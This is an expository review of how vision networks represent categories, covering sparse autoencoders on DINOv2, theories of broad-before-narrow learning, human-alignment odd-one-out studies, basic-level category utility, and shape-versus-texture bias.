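A measure of overall similarity can miss a group if a few directions in the representation account for most of the distance between images. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found such directions by showing networks random noise. Some directions formed smooth waves or grids across the image, even though the noise had no pattern. In a mid-sized version of DINOv3, 2% of the directions behaved this way, and they accounted for 65% of the variation between patches in ordinary photographs. Scaling those directions down, without retraining, raised the network's success at locating the main object in one standard set of photographs from 42.5% to 68.1%. The study compared patches within an image, but the same problem could affect comparisons between whole images.

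Sparse autoencoders avoid relying on one overall distance. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a representation x as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large entries in z, so only a few entries are nonzero for each image. Researchers call the entries of z features and interpret each one by checking which images activate it.

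Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to look for ImageNet's hierarchy in DINOv2, which was trained without labels. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the class token at each of the network's 40 layers. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet categories that activated it and found the narrowest WordNet group containing them all. Coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet categories that activate the feature. For example, a feature that responds to all of ImageNet's shark and ray categories and no others has a coverage of 1.

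In the early layers, the class token carried almost no information about the image, and a simple classifier trained on it failed. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single category or to many unrelated ones, though one responded to seven kinds of bird, a coverage of 0.119. Coverage improved through layers 28 and 32. By layer 36, there were 90 features that each completely covered a group of several categories, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues' measurements therefore show that later layers match the hierarchy better, although they write in their discussion that early layers do.

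These 90 features are less than 1% of the features in that layer, and a feature can cover a whole group most easily when the group is small. ImageNet has only two kinds of whale, but a feature for dogs would have to respond to well over a hundred breeds. The study did not examine the patches in the early layers, which may also hold category information. DINOv2 was trained without WordNet or ImageNet's labels, so any match with the hierarchy came from its images and training task.

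Autoencoders can also miss a hierarchy that is there. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of sparse autoencoder on representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a more recent vision-language model. They linked two features as general and specific if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. The links often made sense, but most of the hierarchies had only about two levels. A common problem was absorption, in which a specific feature such as "tennis racket" takes over from the general feature "tennis", which weakens or switches off. The penalty on activity encourages this, because one active feature is penalized less than two.

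The results were similar for all three vision models, so the shallow hierarchies probably reflect the autoencoders more than the models. One type of autoencoder, which applies several nested limits on activity, found five or six levels in CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), features at successive levels of nested autoencoders also tended to match progressively narrower groups in a taxonomy of species. But when Grandien and colleagues tested a type of autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy, the groups had little meaning.

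CLIP's groups can reflect a shared visual feature or a shared word in captions. A general feature for birds had chickens below it, with roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. The bird group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another general feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which don't look alike but all have "pool" in their captions.

### Why broad distinctions can come first

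*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains why a network might learn broad groups before narrow ones. It analyzes a deep linear network, which has two or more layers of weights but no nonlinear step, such as ReLU, between them. The network learns to predict an item's features from the item's identity. The table shows an example with four items, each with one feature it shares with a partner and one of its own.

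| Feature | Dog | Bird | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has an engine | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| barks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has feathers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has wheels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has a hull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the features, and its singular value measures the strength of that link. Every item here has two features and shares one with its partner. The pattern that groups dog and bird together therefore has a squared singular value of 2 + 1 = 3, and the pattern that contrasts them has 2 − 1 = 1. The same holds for car and boat, so the table has two broad modes with a singular value of √3, or about 1.73, and two fine modes with a singular value of 1. The two broad modes together separate animals from vehicles.

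If the network starts with small random weights, the strength a of a mode grows from its starting value a₀ towards its singular value s along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the speed of training. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final value after about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), so learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value s. With ε = 0.01, the broad modes take about 3.0τ and the fine ones 4.6τ. At 2τ, the network has learned 86% of the broad distinction and 36% of the fine ones.

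The delay depends on the network's depth. In a two-layer network, the size of each layer's update depends on the other layer's weights, so a mode grows faster as it gets larger. With a single layer, the learning time is τ·ln(s/ε), and the broad modes are not learned earlier. The order of learning therefore requires both hierarchical data and a deep network.

The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. A network that has learned only the broad modes assigns both dog and bird the average of their features, so it predicts at half strength that birds bark. The prediction fades as the fine modes develop. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes with young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

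In an ordinary hierarchy like this one, animal always has an advantage over dog under the theory. Basic-level categories such as dog have the advantage only if they are strongly dissimilar to one another. Saxe and colleagues point out that people's preference for basic-level names is usually tested at a later age, so people could still learn broad distinctions first.

An ImageNet classifier, by contrast, is trained to give each image a single label, with no shared features such as "has eyes". If the four items had only their own labels, every singular value would be 1 and there would be no broad mode. Any broad groups in such a classifier would have to come from similarities among the images or from the architecture.

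### Do networks group things for the same reasons as people?

Vision networks agree least with people about broad groups. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) collected new odd-one-out choices from people at different levels of abstraction. When all three images came from very different categories, a ViT trained on labels matched the usual human choice 36% of the time, barely above chance. DINOv2 matched it 57% of the time, and people agreed with one another 62% of the time. When two images belonged to one category and the third did not, networks trained on labels or on matching images with captions agreed with people 82% to 94% of the time. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better.

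In the label-trained ViT, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Such a network can still contain information about broad groups. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports how well the best single number in a representation separates a broad group of ImageNet categories from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.70 for 11 of 12 groups in a label-trained ViT and for 9 of 12 in DINOv2. DINOv2 scored 0.82 for primates but 0.67 for dogs. Evidently, one number can separate a broad group from the rest even when that group hardly affects the overall distances that odd-one-out choices depend on.

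In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues studied what drives those choices by giving a network the odd-one-out task. They simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, a CNN from 2014 trained on ImageNet, over 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then looked for a short list of numbers for each image that could predict the network's choices, and a list for each object that could predict the 4.7 million human choices. No number could be negative and most had to be close to zero, so that each position in the list, or dimension, would stand for a property that an object has or lacks. Predicting the choices took 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

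Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, looked at the images that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether it was semantic (food-related, for example), visual (such as green or round) or mixed. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and only a few were mixed, while most of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. The raters could not classify 5 of the human dimensions and 6 of the network's. Four other networks also leaned towards visual properties, though CLIP did so less. The raters agreed on 82% of their judgements, and a separate check based on a language model's representations showed the same pattern.

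Some of VGG-16's visual dimensions described shape, such as whether an object is round, boxy or tube-like. The network therefore encodes shape information, even though Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of this kind rely more on texture than on shape when classifying images.

Representational similarity analysis of the human and network dimensions gave a correlation of 0.55, but similar dimensions could still represent different things. One of VGG-16's dimensions seemed to represent animals, because its highest-scoring images were mostly animals. But Mahner and colleagues found that some animals scored high on the matching human dimension and very low on the network's. Cages and wire mesh also scored high on the network's dimension, perhaps because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Similarly, a dimension for string-like things included objects that were not string-like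 at all.

Standard interpretation methods had not revealed these differences in the network. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the photographs, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. The same caution applies to the whale features in DINOv2, because a feature that responds to both of ImageNet's whale categories might be responding to smooth, dark bodies in water.

People and VGG-16 often picked the same odd one out for different reasons, and people relied on semantic dimensions even more than the number of such dimensions would suggest. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) found a similar contrast between the brain and neural networks. They used the human odd-one-out dimensions to predict which categories produced the most selective responses in brain scans of three people viewing images from hundreds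 of THINGS categories. A few mostly semantic dimensions were enough for the visual cortex, while predicting the networks' responses took a larger, mostly visual set.

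## Do vision models have a basic level, as people do?

In people, naming, category structure and early learning all tend to favour the basic level. In a vision model, they can favour different levels. An ImageNet classifier has no label for dogs in general, yet it might give all dogs similar representations. It might also learn to separate animals from vehicles long before it separates dogs from cats. Researchers therefore need separate tests for the level of a model's labels, the level its representations separate best and the level it learns first.

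### A score for each level

Rosch and colleagues tried to locate the basic level with cue validity, which is how reliably a feature indicates a category. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, repeat Gregory Murphy's objection that cue validity can never favour a category over a broader one that contains it. Every bird is an animal, so wings indicate an animal at least as reliably as they indicate a bird. The reverse measure, the probability of a feature given the category, usually favours the narrowest category, since robins vary less than birds in general.

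Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed category utility instead. It measures how much better someone can guess an object's features after learning its category. Suppose the person guesses each value of a feature as often as it occurs. A value with probability P(f) then produces a correct guess with probability P(f)², because the guess and the object must both have that value. Once the person knows that the object belongs to category c, the probability becomes P(f|c)². For a level with K categories, the average category utility is:

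CU = (1/K) · Σ_c P(c) · Σ_f [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Here P(c) is the share of objects in category c, and the inner sum covers every value of every feature. A feature that all the objects share, such as black ink among newspapers, adds nothing. Splitting a category never makes features harder to predict, so without the division by K, no broader level could score higher than the narrowest one.

This example has eight objects: two dogs, two birds, two cars and two boats. Each object has five features. Three describe its shape and have a different value for each of the four basic-level categories. The fourth is whether the object is alive, which separates animals from vehicles. The fifth is whether its surface is light or dark, which differs within each pair. The table shows how many of the five features a person should guess correctly on average.

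| What the person knows | Shape (3 features) | Alive | Surface | Total | Gain | Categories | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | – | – | – |
| Superordinate category | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Basic-level category | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 4 | 0.688 |
| Subordinate category | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.25 | 8 | 0.406 |

The basic level wins narrowly. But the result changes if the observer encodes different features of the same eight objects:

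| Features encoded, besides "alive" | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shape, 1 surface | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.406 |
| 2 shape, 1 surface | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 1 shape, 1 surface | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.219 |
| 3 shape, 6 surface | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.719 |

An observer who notices little about shape does best with broad categories like animal and vehicle, while one who notices many surface markings does best with individual kinds. The second observer resembles an expert, such as the airplane mechanic in Rosch's study. A network's best level could likewise differ from people's because it encodes different features.

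The choice of formula matters too. Gluck and Corter also gave a version that measures uncertainty with logarithms. The two versions nearly always agreed in their applications, but they disagree on the eight objects. With three shape features, the logarithmic version gives the superordinate level 2.0 bits and the basic level 1.75. In that version, narrowing four possible shapes to two counts as much as narrowing two to one, whereas with squared probabilities it counts half as much. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) proposes that people's categories maximise a related logarithmic measure, the mutual information between categories and features.

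Corter and Gluck tested the squared version on lists of features for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, taken from the psychologists Tversky and Hemenway. Basic-level categories such as apple and chair averaged between 1.13 and 1.54, and subordinate ones between 0.69 and 0.84. The superordinate categories scored zero automatically, because the calculation for fruit, for example, included only fruit. When Corter and Gluck added an invented contrasting category that shared no features with the original, only five of the nine basic-level categories still scored best. All three kinds of fruit scored lower than fruit itself. Apple and peach scored best again when the invented category shared two of fruit's features, so the best level also depends on which other categories are included.

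Artificial categories provide a cleaner test. The psychologists Hoffmann and Ziessler taught people three invented category hierarchies and measured how quickly they could verify a drawing's category. People were fastest at the top level of one hierarchy, the middle of another and the bottom of the third. Category utility predicted the order of reaction times in all three, apart from a tie in one version of the measure, while cue validity always predicted that the top level would be fastest.

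### What vision-language models call things

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested how two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, name objects. They took 50 photographs from each of ecoset's 565 categories and asked the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words". They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained ecoset's name for the category. By this measure, Llama gave basic-level answers for 60% of the 28,250 photographs and Molmo for 52%.

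Sawyer and colleagues took anything above 50% as evidence of a human-like preference. That threshold is low, given that Rosch's students gave the basic-level name about 99% of the time. But the count probably understates the models' preference, because matching words would also reject synonyms and recognition errors, which are not necessarily broader or narrower names.

The researchers also looked for two finer patterns seen in people. The first is that people use subordinate names more often for man-made things than for living ones. By the paper's counts, Llama used the basic-level name for 63.0% of biological photographs and 58.8% of the others, and Molmo for 54.0% and 51.3%. The researchers report test statistics of 38 and 30, which are far too large for those counts. When recalculated from the counts, the differences are about seven and four times their standard errors. This calculation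 still treats all the photographs as independent, although each category supplied 50 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, especially for Molmo.

Experts also use narrower names in their own field. Sawyer and colleagues told the models to name the kind of expert who would study the object, claim to be one, and then describe the object. Basic-level names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. This fits the human pattern, but the researchers capped every answer at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the claim of expertise used up some of them, so some answers may have ended before they reached the object. The count also doesn't show whether narrower names replaced the missing basic-level ones. The expert prompt affected man-made things more in Llama. In Molmo it affected living things more, and the difference between living and man-made things disappeared.

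Models could produce most of these results by copying how people use words. Ecoset's categories were chosen partly by how often people use their names, so a model that had only learned to produce common words for pictures would score well. Text about specialists contains more specialist terms, which could explain the effect of the expert prompt.

Much of these models' knowledge of hierarchies seems to come from text. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven vision-language models, including members of the Llama and Molmo families, with the text-only models they were built from. They asked questions such as whether a cat is an animal, with false alternatives such as vehicle. The two models in most pairs did about equally well, though the basic version of Llama was an exception.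 Visual training also barely changed the similarities between word representations, which had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 within each pair. It did help most models apply this knowledge to questions about written descriptions of scenes. The study tested knowledge of categories, not the choice of a name, so it makes copying plausible but doesn't prove it.

Names may also affect what a model represents. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes an experiment in which vision-language models learned arbitrary names for shapes, such as "Mary", "cup" or a random string of characters. Afterwards, it was easier to identify the shapes from the models' internal representations. The extra practice with the shapes might explain the improvement equally well. But if names do have this effect, a model trained on captions that mostly say "dog" might learn to represent dogs as a group, as well as what to call them.

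### Changing the labels and keeping the photographs

In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) tested how changing the level of the labels, but not the photographs, affects an image classifier. They trained one CNN design on ImageNet with either the usual 1,000 labels or the 308 basic-level labels of Wang and Cottrell. They also trained a network on labels from one level, then continued its training with labels from both.

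Dogs formed several separate clusters in the representation when the network was trained with the usual labels, but one tight cluster when it was trained with basic-level labels. The basic-level network also separated natural things from man-made ones, a distinction absent from its labels. It put dogs on a branch of their own, perhaps because they make up over a tenth of ImageNet.

The researchers then compared the networks with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 images. The network trained on the usual labels explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the basic-level network explained 57%. Adding basic-level labels late in training also gave 57%, but starting with them and adding the narrower labels later gave only 41%. However, an earlier network trained only on the usual labels had matched people about as well as the basic-level network, so basic-level labels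 are not necessary to reach that score.

Peterson and colleagues also simulated a word-learning experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" often extend the word to other breeds, but less so after seeing three Dalmatians. In the simulation, they averaged the network's representations of the n examples and gave each test image a score proportional to e^(−nd), where d is its distance from the average. The network trained with the usual labels hardly extended the word beyond Dalmatians, while the networks trained with basic-level labels extended it to other breeds much as people do. All the networks extended the word less after three examples, but the n in the formula guarantees some of that decrease, so the difference between the networks after one example is more informative.

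These networks separated the basic level because their training labels marked it. Without such labels, there was only a weak tendency to extend a word from one breed to others, presumably because dogs look similar. This is some evidence that the photographs themselves contain a basic level, but the labels provided much more information about it.

### Typical and untypical members

People also readily judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. A robin, for instance, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. A model could classify the same animals as birds that people do and still represent the penguin as the most typical one.

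In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues found that people's typicality ratings correlated with the confidence of image classifiers. *What is the doggest dog?* later compared 42 ImageNet networks, including CNNs and ViTs, and found that the networks largely agreed with one another and with people about which members of a category were typical.

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, set a harder test. Each of about 30 participants per category had seen five photographs and chosen the most and the least typical. A model had to predict both choices, which random guessing would achieve 5% of the time. The researchers took representations from five ViTs and combined each with three theories of what makes a member typical:

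- The prototype theory measures closeness to the category's average.
- The exemplar theory measures closeness to many individual members.
- The decision-bound theory measures distance from the boundary with other categories, so an extreme member can score higher than an average one.

The best combination, prototypes with a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, predicted both choices 15.3% of the time. Predictions based on other participants' answers were right about 33% of the time, so the models capture part of typicality but miss much of what people agree on. No combination was significantly better than all the others, so the results don't settle which theory is right. The decision-bound models were clearly the best at classifying photographs but not at predicting typicality, which makes a classifier's accuracy a poor guide to whether its categories have the same centres as people's.

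The two lines of evidence are compatible. Networks' rankings from typical to untypical can broadly match people's even when the networks fail to pick the best and worst of five photographs, especially if several are about equally typical.

### Agreement above and below the basic level

In odd-one-out tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), vision models agreed with people least when comparing very different categories. Agreement was also limited for fine distinctions within a category. Most networks matched the usual human choice 46% to 58% of the time, and the original DINO reached 63%, close to the 66% agreement among people.

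The researchers then tried to correct the networks. They started with SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, and learned a linear transformation of its representations that best predicted people's odd-one-out choices, including how much people disagreed. This raised its agreement with people on the THINGS photographs from 44% to 62%, against an estimated ceiling of 67%. They then used the transformed model as a teacher, to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters and pick the odd one out in 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

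Other networks learned to reproduce the teacher's answers. For each question, the teacher assigns probabilities p to the three possible pairs, and the network assigns probabilities q. Training minimises:

Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + λ‖θ₀ − θ‖²

The first term penalises disagreement with the teacher. The second penalises changes from the network's original weights θ₀, which helps preserve the finer distinctions the network had already learned.

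| Odd-one-out question | Before correction | After correction | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three images within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two images from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Corrected networks could exceed the agreement among people because they were scored against the majority answer, and individual participants often differ from it. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For questions about very different categories, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

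The correction pulled images of the same basic-level category closer together, pulled images of the same superordinate category somewhat closer, and pushed different superordinate categories apart. Images of lizards moved away from the plants and fruits that resembled them and towards other animals. Better agreement with people was the aim, since the teacher had learned from human choices, but the new questions used a separate set of judgments from 473 people. The corrected networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images after seeing one example per category, so the changes were useful for more than imitating the teacher.

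Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on ecoset, which has basic-level labels, and found that they struggled badly to match human judgments. This limits what we can conclude from Peterson's experiment. Basic-level labels can bring breeds of dog together, but they contain no information about whether dogs should be closer to lizards or to cars. Closing most of the gap in these broader relations required human similarity judgments.

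### Which level comes first, with and without language

In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn broad distinctions first unless basic-level categories are unusually dissimilar. Wang and Cottrell imposed a different order by training a CNN on 308 basic-level categories before the 1,000 ImageNet labels. The right label was among its five best guesses for 82.1% of images, compared with 80.1% for the standard network. A network that spent the same extra time on the usual labels reached 81.2%, as did one that began with about 300 randomly chosen categories, so starting at the basic level added about one percentage point over equally long training. The experiment shows that this order can help a network, but not that networks learn in this order without being made to.

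Experiments with monkeys show which distinctions an animal can learn without words. Neuroscientists trained three macaques to drag a picture to one of two boxes according to a hidden rule, and rewarded correct choices with juice. The rules included animate or inanimate, natural or man-made, mammal or other animal, and human or monkey. The monkeys learned broad and narrow rules at similar speeds, each within a few days. They showed no sign of a basic-level advantage in learning, although the tasks were not matched for visual difficulty.

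On thousands of new photographs, the monkeys applied three of the broad rules correctly 75% to 93% of the time, so they had not just memorised pictures. They mostly did as well with kinds of object they had not seen in training as with familiar ones. When the researchers assigned kinds of object to the boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and did worse on new pictures of the same kinds. The monkeys could tell animate from inanimate things even in silhouettes and cartoons, and mammals from other animals even after the researchers had distorted the texture. But they could not apply the animate rule to images that kept only intermediate visual features such as texture and coarse form.

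Language is therefore not necessary for learning superordinate categories from pictures. However, the monkeys received juice for correct groupings, which guided their learning much as labels guide a network's, so the experiments don't show which categories monkeys would form on their own. The results are also compatible with the copying explanation for how Llama and Molmo name things, because being able to learn a category doesn't determine what to call its members.

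Two of the sorting rules depended more on human knowledge. Monkeys scored only 46% to 64% when sorting objects related to fire from objects related to water, and did no better than chance at separating Western from Eastern cultural objects. Networks trained only on images also did poorly, scoring 53% to 75% on the fire and water task and 46% to 60% on the cultural one. CLIP, which was trained with captions, did better and scored above chance on both. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of successes and errors was most like that of networks trained without language, and people's was most like that of CLIP and SigLIP. But people were nearly perfect on every task, so they may resemble the models trained with captions partly because those models made fewer mistakes.

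## When shape and texture disagree, which do models follow?

The macaques could still tell mammals from other animals after researchers had distorted the texture, so they must have relied on other cues. This kind of test is harder to interpret for a network, which may fail just because a distorted image looks unlike anything in its training data. Geirhos and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet. They chose 160 photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The networks did about as well on greyscale copies, but much worse than people on black silhouettes of the same objects, and worse still on pictures reduced to edges. The networks may have needed the missing texture, but the silhouettes and edge drawings were also unlike their training images.

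To get around this, the researchers made images that had both a shape and a texture, each from a different category.

### A cat with elephant skin

Their best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made it with style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. The method runs both source images through a trained CNN. The responses of the CNN's deeper layers to the cat photograph record roughly what is where. To capture the texture of the elephant skin, the program takes every pair of filters in a layer, multiplies their responses at each position and adds up the products:

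Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ · Fⱼₚ

Here Fᵢₚ is the response of filter i at position p. The sum covers all positions, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. This fits the definition of texture as a region whose statistics stay the same throughout. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its deep responses are close to the cat's and its values of G are close to the elephant skin's.

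ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, gave the original photograph a 71% probability of showing a tabby cat. For the combined image, its top three predictions were Indian elephant at 64%, indri (a kind of lemur) at 26% and black swan at 10%.

The full test uses sixteen everyday categories, of which five are animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The researchers grouped ImageNet's narrower labels into these categories, so "tabby cat" counts as cat. Each category supplied three textures and ten photographs on a white background. The researchers used only textures that all four networks recognised when shown alone, because a network that couldn't recognise a texture might have followed the shape for that reason. They made five images for each combination of shape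 category and texture category, 1,280 in all. The scores exclude the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people in their twenties took the same test in a laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise limits how long the brain can process the image, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process it in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. They were asked which object they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer.

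The shape-bias score, in the form given by *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), is:

shape-bias score = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)]

N(shape) is the number of answers that match the shape's category, and N(texture) is the number that match the texture's. Answers that match neither are left out of the score. If a network gives 600 shape answers, 200 texture answers and 400 others, its score is 75%. A network with 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 1,160 others would get the same score, even though it recognised almost nothing. This matters because a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks.

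| | Shape-bias score | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These four networks date from 2012 to 2015. Geirhos and colleagues found the same preference for texture in three other ImageNet-trained CNNs, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact. A network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also favoured texture.

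The gap between people and networks depends partly on how the images are made. In another experiment, the researchers cut each texture to the silhouette of an object and showed the results to 32 people. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before. Style transfer also has a weakness, because the transferred texture can carry recognisable contours from its source, as examples in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* show.

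### Replacing textures with paintings

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks favoured texture because texture was enough to predict ImageNet's labels. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which each photograph takes on the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. One beagle might have the brushstrokes of a seascape and another those of a portrait, so texture no longer predicts the label well, though the outlines mostly survive. The researchers used a faster style transfer method for this dataset than for the test images, so that a network could not do well on the test just by learning the artefacts of one method.

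Training ResNet-50 on the stylised images raised its shape-bias score from 22% to 81%, so the same architecture can rely mainly on shape or on texture, depending on the images it is trained on.

The researchers also checked whether the paintings had removed the useful texture. They tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that classify an image from small patches and cannot use how the patches are arranged. The smallest patches were 9 by 9 pixels, less than a six-hundredth of the area of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's five highest-ranked labels.

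| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The first column supports the researchers' suspicion, since a network that sees only tiny patches can do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same kind of network does badly on the stylised images, though the BagNet with 33-pixel patches still had the right label among its guesses almost half the time. A patch of that size can hold an eye or part of a wheel, so stylising the images seems to have left much of their local shape intact. The rise to 81% shows that ResNet-50 came to rely less on texture, but it may have switched to parts of objects rather than whole outlines.

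The network trained on stylised images also did well on ordinary ones. Its five best guesses included the right ImageNet label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the standard network's did so for only 16.4% of stylised images. But the researchers started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of the success with ordinary photographs may come from that earlier training.

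Geirhos and colleagues hoped that relying on shape would also make networks more robust, because rain or camera noise changes texture more than outlines. But a strong preference for shape is evidently not enough to make a network robust in general. On a standard set of fifteen kinds of image damage, including noise, blur and fog, the network with the 81% shape-bias score, trained on stylised images alone, had an error score of 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the standard network. It handled several kinds of noise better than the standard network, but most kinds of blur worse. A network trained on both ordinary and stylised images had an error score of 69.3.

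### Four-year-olds

People already strongly prefer shape in this test by the age of four. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, showed 240 of the images to 52 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and to three adults. They presented the task to the children as a game and explained that the pictures had stuck together in the hot sun. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the children then had unlimited time to point to one of sixteen icons.

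The 4- to 6-year-olds scored 88% for shape bias, and all the age groups scored between about 88% and 97%. The youngest children were not simply better at the task than the networks, since in related experiments with undistorted greyscale photographs they recognised only 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults. The formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture category, so a child who makes many such mistakes can still get a high score.

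This test uses familiar objects and names, unlike the dax task, but shape seems to guide children in both tasks. Because a four-year-old has already learned many nouns, the result doesn't show whether learning words produced the preference.

### Larger networks and image generators

Later networks came closer to the human score. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks on the same images. ViTs relied on shape more than most standard CNNs did, but no network matched people. The score also rose with the strength of adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes calculated to fool it. However, those networks became more sensitive to random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Training on more data, between 14 million and 940 million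 images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, helped most with unusual images such as sketches and blurred photographs.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a ViT trained on about 4 billion images and then on ImageNet. One version had a shape-bias score of 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time. Finishing training on ImageNet therefore doesn't always produce a strong texture bias.

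The record did not last long. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, took models that generate images from text and used them to classify images instead. Suppose the test image is a dog with the texture of clocks. The researchers add random noise to it and have the model remove the noise, guided by the prompt "A bad photo of a dog". They do the same with "clock" and the other fourteen categories. The answer is the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original image, averaged over many amounts of noise:

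answer = the category y that minimises E[wₜ · ‖x − x̃(xₜ, y, t)‖²]

Here x is the test image, xₜ is a copy with noise level t, and x̃ is the model's reconstruction. The weight wₜ makes reconstructions from less noisy copies count more. The researchers used this method for Imagen and Stable Diffusion. A third generator, Parti, builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise, and can directly compute how probable an image is for each prompt.

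The table compares the generators with other networks. The accuracy figures cover seventeen sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The last column measures how consistently a model makes mistakes on the same images as people, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Shape-bias score | Accuracy on unusual images | Agreement with people's mistakes |
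|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT, 22 billion weights | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT trained on 14 million images | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

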